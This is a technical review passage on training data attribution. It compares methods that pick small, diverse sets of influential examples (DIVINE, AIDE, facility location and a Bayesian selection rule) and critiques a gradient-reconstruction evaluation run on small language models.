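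This suggests that recurring examples may bother developers less than the argument from overlap implies, since someone looking for a fault in a group of examples is usually trying to explain more than one prediction. People who use a model's predictions in their work may see it differently. *Exploring Practitioner Perspectives On Training Data Attribution Explanations* (2023), another interview study, found that these users' priorities differ from developers' priorities, although both groups liked the idea of learning about a model through its training data.

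Interviews are weak evidence about what would help people, and Nguyen and colleagues recruited their interviewees from their own network. Neither study ran a direct test, which would show people explanations with and without the recurring examples and then ask them to predict the model's next output or find the faulty data.

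## Choosing a small set of examples to show

A user can read perhaps five or ten training examples, so a developer has to choose a few from a long ranking. The highest-scoring examples are often near-copies of one another. This redundancy within one query's set is a separate problem from the same examples appearing in the sets for different queries.

In the table below, two queries get three examples each. The letters stand for different content and the numbers for near-copies of it.

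| Set for query 1 | Set for query 2 | Redundancy within sets | Overlap between sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| a1, a2, a3 | b1, b2, b3 | High | None |
| a1, b1, c1 | a1, b1, c1 | None | Complete |
| a1, x, y | b1, x, y | None | Two of three examples |

Replacing the near-copies in the first row with two unusual examples, x and y, removes the redundancy but creates overlap. Normalisation can remove overlap but create redundancy. For the query "Vasyukov", Barshan and colleagues' relative influence selected surnames that were specific to the query but nearly the same as one another.

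### Scores that ignore the rest of the set

Most methods score a set by adding up its members' scores. Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek (2026), in *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution*, point out that this over-counts near-duplicates. In the practical version of their method, a set's score is the amount by which training on it alone would reduce uncertainty about the query's output. They build the set one example at a time, always adding the example $x$ with the highest

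$$\frac{v_{x,q}^2}{\sigma^2+v_x}.$$

Here $v_{x,q}$ is the covariance between the model's outputs for $x$ and for the query, $v_x$ is the variance of the output for $x$, and $\sigma^2$ is the assumed noise in the labels. Both $v$ terms shrink as the set gains similar examples.

For example, suppose all output gradients have length 1, and the query has a cosine of 0.8 with example $a$ and 0.6 with an example $b$ unrelated to $a$. With $\sigma^2=1$, $a$ scores 0.32 and $b$ scores 0.18, so the method picks $a$ first. An exact copy of $a$ also starts at 0.32, but its score falls to 0.11 once $a$ is picked, so the method picks $b$ second. With $\sigma^2=100$, the copy loses only 2% of its score and is picked before $b$. The method therefore removes redundancy only if the noise setting is low enough.

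According to *Finding Most Influential Sets* (2026), training examples can also reinforce or mask one another, so the examples with the largest individual effects may not have the largest joint effect. *Most Influential Subset Selection* (2024) compares simple ranking with an adaptive method that recomputes the scores after each choice. The adaptive method found sets with larger actual effects at every size tested, but it retrains the model for each example it adds.

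### DIVINE

The other selection methods take the attribution scores as given and add a term for variety. They also work greedily, adding whichever example improves the objective most. The following five candidates show how the methods differ. The similarity between $b$ and $b'$ is 0.8, $a'$ has a similarity of 0.3 to both, and $o$ is an outlier with a similarity of 0.1 to every other candidate.

| Candidate | Influence | Similarity to query | Similarity to $a$ |
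|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ | 1.00 | 0.9 | 1.00 |
| $a'$ | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.95 |
| $b$ | 0.70 | 0.6 | 0.30 |
| $b'$ | 0.65 | 0.6 | 0.30 |
| $o$ | 0.60 | 0.1 | 0.10 |

All three methods choose $a$ first. Ranking by influence alone would add its near-copy $a'$.

Bhatt, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *DIVINE*, maximise

$$\sum_{i\in S} I_i+\gamma R(S),\qquad R(S)=\kappa-\sum_{u,v\in S}\phi(u,v),$$

where $I_i$ is the influence of example $i$, $\phi$ is the similarity between two examples and $\kappa$ is a constant. The sum counts every pair twice, so apart from a constant, adding $x$ to $\{a\}$ gains $I_x-2\gamma\,\phi(a,x)$. With $\gamma=0.2$, $a'$ gains 0.57, $b$ gains 0.58 and $o$ gains 0.56, so DIVINE adds $b$. With $\gamma=0.3$ the gains are 0.38, 0.52 and 0.54, and it adds the outlier. Bhatt and colleagues acknowledge that their method can return a diverse set of outliers if those are influential.

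They suggest choosing $\gamma$ either by accepting a fixed loss of influence, such as 10%, or by maximising the average distance between the selected examples. On a dataset of clothing images, giving up 10% of the influence increased diversity by 50%.

Bhatt and colleagues also tested whether diverse examples help people. Twenty participants saw five or ten training points from a two-dimensional dataset and drew the line they thought separated the classes. With ten points, the cosine similarity between the drawn and true boundaries averaged 0.99 for DIVINE, 0.39 for influence functions and 0.33 for random points. But these points were chosen to explain the whole model, and points spread over the plane make a boundary easier to draw.

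When the examples were meant to explain a single misclassified image, 50% of another group of 20 participants preferred DIVINE's examples, 30% preferred those from relative influence, and 20% preferred those from influence functions. One participant complained that DIVINE's sets may include "conflicting and uncomparable" items, a reasonable worry when the goal is to explain one prediction.

### AIDE

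*AIDE* (Nematov, Sacharidis and colleagues, 2024) first sorts the training examples into four groups, by whether they support or oppose the prediction and whether they have the predicted label. For a correct prediction, it shows the user supporting examples of both labels. For an ambiguous prediction, it shows supporting examples with the predicted label and opposing examples with the other label. For a wrong prediction, it shows all four groups.

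In one case a model mistook a fish for a dog. The supporting dog pictures and the opposing fish pictures all contained people, which suggested that the model associated people with dogs. Nematov and colleagues then found other pictures of fish with people that the model had misclassified.

Within each group, AIDE keeps only examples whose influence is extreme, more than three times the interquartile range beyond the nearer quartile. This filter keeps high-influence outliers, so a separate term has to push down the irrelevant ones. AIDE chooses the set $E$ that maximises

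$$\sum_{z\in E}\bigl(\alpha\,|I(z,q)|+\beta P(z,q)\bigr)+\gamma D(E),$$

where $P$ is the similarity to the query and $D$ is 1 minus the average similarity between the selected examples. Nematov and colleagues report using $\alpha=0.2$, $\beta=0.8$ and $\gamma=0.5$. If all five candidates belong to one group and pass the filter, $b$ adds $0.2\times0.7+0.8\times0.6+0.5\times0.7=0.97$ to $\{a\}$. The near-copy adds 0.94 and the outlier only 0.65.

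AIDE also seems to reduce overlap. Nematov and colleagues took 100 text messages and compared the explanation for each with those for its ten most similar and ten least similar messages. Influence functions often gave similar explanations even for dissimilar messages, while AIDE distinguished similar pairs from dissimilar ones about as well as relative influence did. This is probably due to the similarity term $P$, since $D$ depends only on one query's set.

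Nematov and colleagues also tested AIDE on text messages relabelled by simple rules. Between 88% and 99% of its supporting examples followed the relevant rule, compared with 52% to 93% for influence functions. AIDE had an advantage because it restricts its supporting examples to those with the predicted label, which excludes many wrong answers. The user study, with 33 participants, did not compare AIDE with any other method.

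### Facility location

DIVINE's penalty compares the selected examples only with one another. Facility location also asks how well they represent the examples left out. *A brief note on submodular optimization* (2025) describes the idea with customers who each use the best of the open facilities. Here the candidates are both the customers and the possible locations:

$$F(S)=\sum_{i\in V}\max_{j\in S}\text{sim}_{ij}.$$

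After the first choice, $a$ represents itself perfectly and $a'$ almost perfectly. It represents $b$ and $b'$ only at 0.3 and $o$ at 0.1. Adding $a'$ raises $F$ by 0.05. Adding $b$ raises it by 1.2, of which 0.7 comes from $b$ itself and 0.5 from $b'$. Adding the outlier $o$ raises it by only 0.9 because $o$ represents nothing else.

Adding an example never lowers $F$, and each addition helps less as the set grows, so greedy selection achieves at least 63% of the best possible value. Bhatt and colleagues cite the same guarantee for DIVINE, but it doesn't hold for every $\gamma$, because their penalty can lower the objective as the set grows. *Coresets for Data-efficient Training of Machine Learning Models* (2019) uses facility location for another purpose, choosing a weighted subset whose gradients approximate those of the full training data.

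Schoenegger and Roth combine the gain in coverage, $\Delta_j$, with influence:

$$\frac{(\Delta_j+1)^{\lambda}}{c_j^{\,1-\lambda}}.$$

The cost $c_j$ is lowest for the most influential candidate. With $\lambda=0$ only influence counts, and with $\lambda=1$ only coverage counts. If the costs of the five candidates are scaled linearly with influence, from 1 for the most influential to 5 for the least, the near-copy $a'$ has a cost of 1.5 and $b$ has a cost of 4. At $\lambda=0.5$, $a'$ still scores higher than $b$, 0.84 to 0.74. At $\lambda=0.75$, $b$ scores higher, 1.28 to 0.94.

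Schoenegger and Roth choose only among the 100 highest-ranked training examples for each query. If two queries have the same 100 candidates, selecting purely for coverage gives both the same set, even if the queries are about different things. So this method can remove redundancy within each set without reducing the overlap between queries.

### Reconstructing the query's gradient

Schoenegger and Roth compared these methods on OLMo2-1B, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-0.5B, three language models they fine-tuned with adapters on instruction data. They selected examples for 1,000 queries. The rankings came from DataInf, from the gradient similarity method LESS, and from BM25, the keyword search that beat TrackStar at finding passages that state a fact.

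They judged each set by how well a weighted average of its gradients reproduces the query's gradient:

$$\xi=\frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|g_q\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\bigl\|g_q-\sum_i t_i g_i\bigr\|^2},\qquad t_i\ge0,\quad \sum_i t_i=1.$$

They report $10\log_{10}\xi$ in decibels. Replacing the weighted average with a vector of zeros would give 0 dB, so a negative score means that the selected gradients do worse than zeros would. The table shows results for sets of ten, where "most influential" means the largest absolute scores, or the greatest word overlap for BM25.

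| Selection | DataInf | LESS | BM25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most influential | −22.87 | −22.28 | +22.24 |
| AIDE | −20.70 | −20.39 | +22.08 |
| DIVINE | −17.31 | −19.63 | +23.77 |
| Facility location, $\lambda=0.5$ | −20.26 | −20.21 | +30.00 |
| Facility location, $\lambda=1$ | −19.54 | −19.28 | +15.50 |
| Random | −2.57 | −2.57 | −2.57 |
| Least influential | −0.14 | −0.14 | −1.01 |

Selections of only the most helpful examples, which are closer to an ordinary top-k set, scored −21.52 dB with DataInf and −21.81 dB with LESS. Variety improved the gradient-based selections by a few decibels, but they still scored far below random ones. Schoenegger and Roth conclude that the most influential examples are on average less relevant to the query than randomly selected ones.

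### Gradient length in the reconstruction score

A score of −22.87 dB means the squared error is about 194 times the squared length of the query's gradient, since $10^{2.287}\approx194$. The weighted average therefore differs from the query's gradient by about 14 times that gradient's length, so it must be at least 13 times as long. An average can't be longer than its longest member, so these sets must typically contain very long gradients.

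Irrelevance alone can't produce such a low score. With equal weights, ten gradients as long as the query's but unrelated to it and to one another would score −0.4 dB. Even ten that pointed in exactly the opposite direction to the query's would score −6 dB.

This happens because the weights must sum to 1, so the score can't scale down a set of long gradients. Schoenegger and Roth's method makes this worse by first finding the best weights without any restriction, then moving to the nearest weights that satisfy the rule, even if other permitted weights would fit the query much better. The next table shows the consequences for a query with gradient $(1,0)$.

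| Selected gradients | Weights | Score |
|---|---|---|
| $(10,0)$, perfectly aligned but long | 1 | −19 dB |
| $(0,0.01)$, unrelated and almost zero | 1 | 0 dB |
| Both, with Schoenegger and Roth's procedure | 0.55 and 0.45 | −13 dB |
| Both, with the best permitted weights | 0.10 and 0.90 | +41 dB |

The perfectly aligned example scores far worse than the unrelated one, which helps explain why the least influential examples beat random selection. Schoenegger and Roth consider that result desirable because removing such examples is least likely to change the prediction, but an example that has no effect on a prediction can hardly explain it.

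The paper's appendix contains further evidence that the weights adapt poorly. The weights have an average Euclidean length of 0.34, while ten equal weights would have a length of 0.32. If the 0.34 average is for sets of ten, the score mostly measures the error of a plain average.

The appendix also lists alternative constraints, including weights that needn't sum to 1. Schoenegger and Roth say that preliminary experiments showed no substantial differences in the final rankings, but for these alternatives they report only statistics about the weights, not scores for the selection methods. With the best unrestricted weights, no set could score below 0 dB, because setting every weight to zero gives a score of 0 dB. The large negative scores would therefore disappear, although the most influential examples might still rank below random ones.

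It is unclear why the selected gradients are so long. Schoenegger and Roth normalised the gradients before computing the influence rankings, so length should not have directly raised an example's rank. Perhaps examples with short answers have longer gradients that also share a direction with many queries. Scaling every gradient to length 1 before computing $\xi$ would show whether the most influential examples also point in less relevant directions than random ones. Until someone does this, the result is good evidence of a mismatch in length but weak evidence that the selected examples are irrelevant.

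BM25's positive scores are harder to dismiss, because a gradient has to match the query's in both direction and length to reconstruct it well. At +22.24 dB, the remaining error is 0.6% of the query gradient's squared length. But the combined scores average $\xi$ over the three models, and a few excellent reconstructions can dominate the average. With facility location at $\lambda=0.5$, Qwen2.5-0.5B reached 34.3 dB and contributed about 90% of the average $\xi$ behind the combined result of 30 dB. The queries also came from the same instruction dataset as the candidates, so BM25 may have found near-copies for some of them.

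### The fine-tuning check

Schoenegger and Roth also checked whether sets with higher scores support the model's output. They trained each model for one step on the selected examples and measured how much more likely its original response was than after one step on random examples. To test the procedure, they trained on the query itself, which made the response more likely than training on a random example did 98.5% of the time.

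Across all sets, the rank correlation between the reconstruction score and this measure was only 0.09. Among sets that scored above 0 dB, it was 0.58, which Schoenegger and Roth take as support for the score. But the 0.58 depends on which method chose the examples. The table shows the correlations for sets above 0 dB.

| Ranking method | Llama-3.2-1B | OLMo2-1B | Qwen2.5-0.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
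| DataInf | −0.06 | −0.42 | −0.12 |
| LESS | −0.21 | −0.38 | −0.06 |

For the two influence methods, a higher score went with slightly less support for the response, except in OLMo2-1B, where it went with considerably less. So the check supports using the score for examples found by keyword search, but not for comparing sets chosen by influence.

If examples support a response after one more training step, that also doesn't show that the model originally learned the response from them. Anders and colleagues found that 34% of the top 100 documents from keyword search were among the 1,000 most influential of 100,000, compared with 1% expected by chance. Keyword search can therefore find some influential examples with little computation, but about two thirds of its top documents fell outside the 1,000 most influential.
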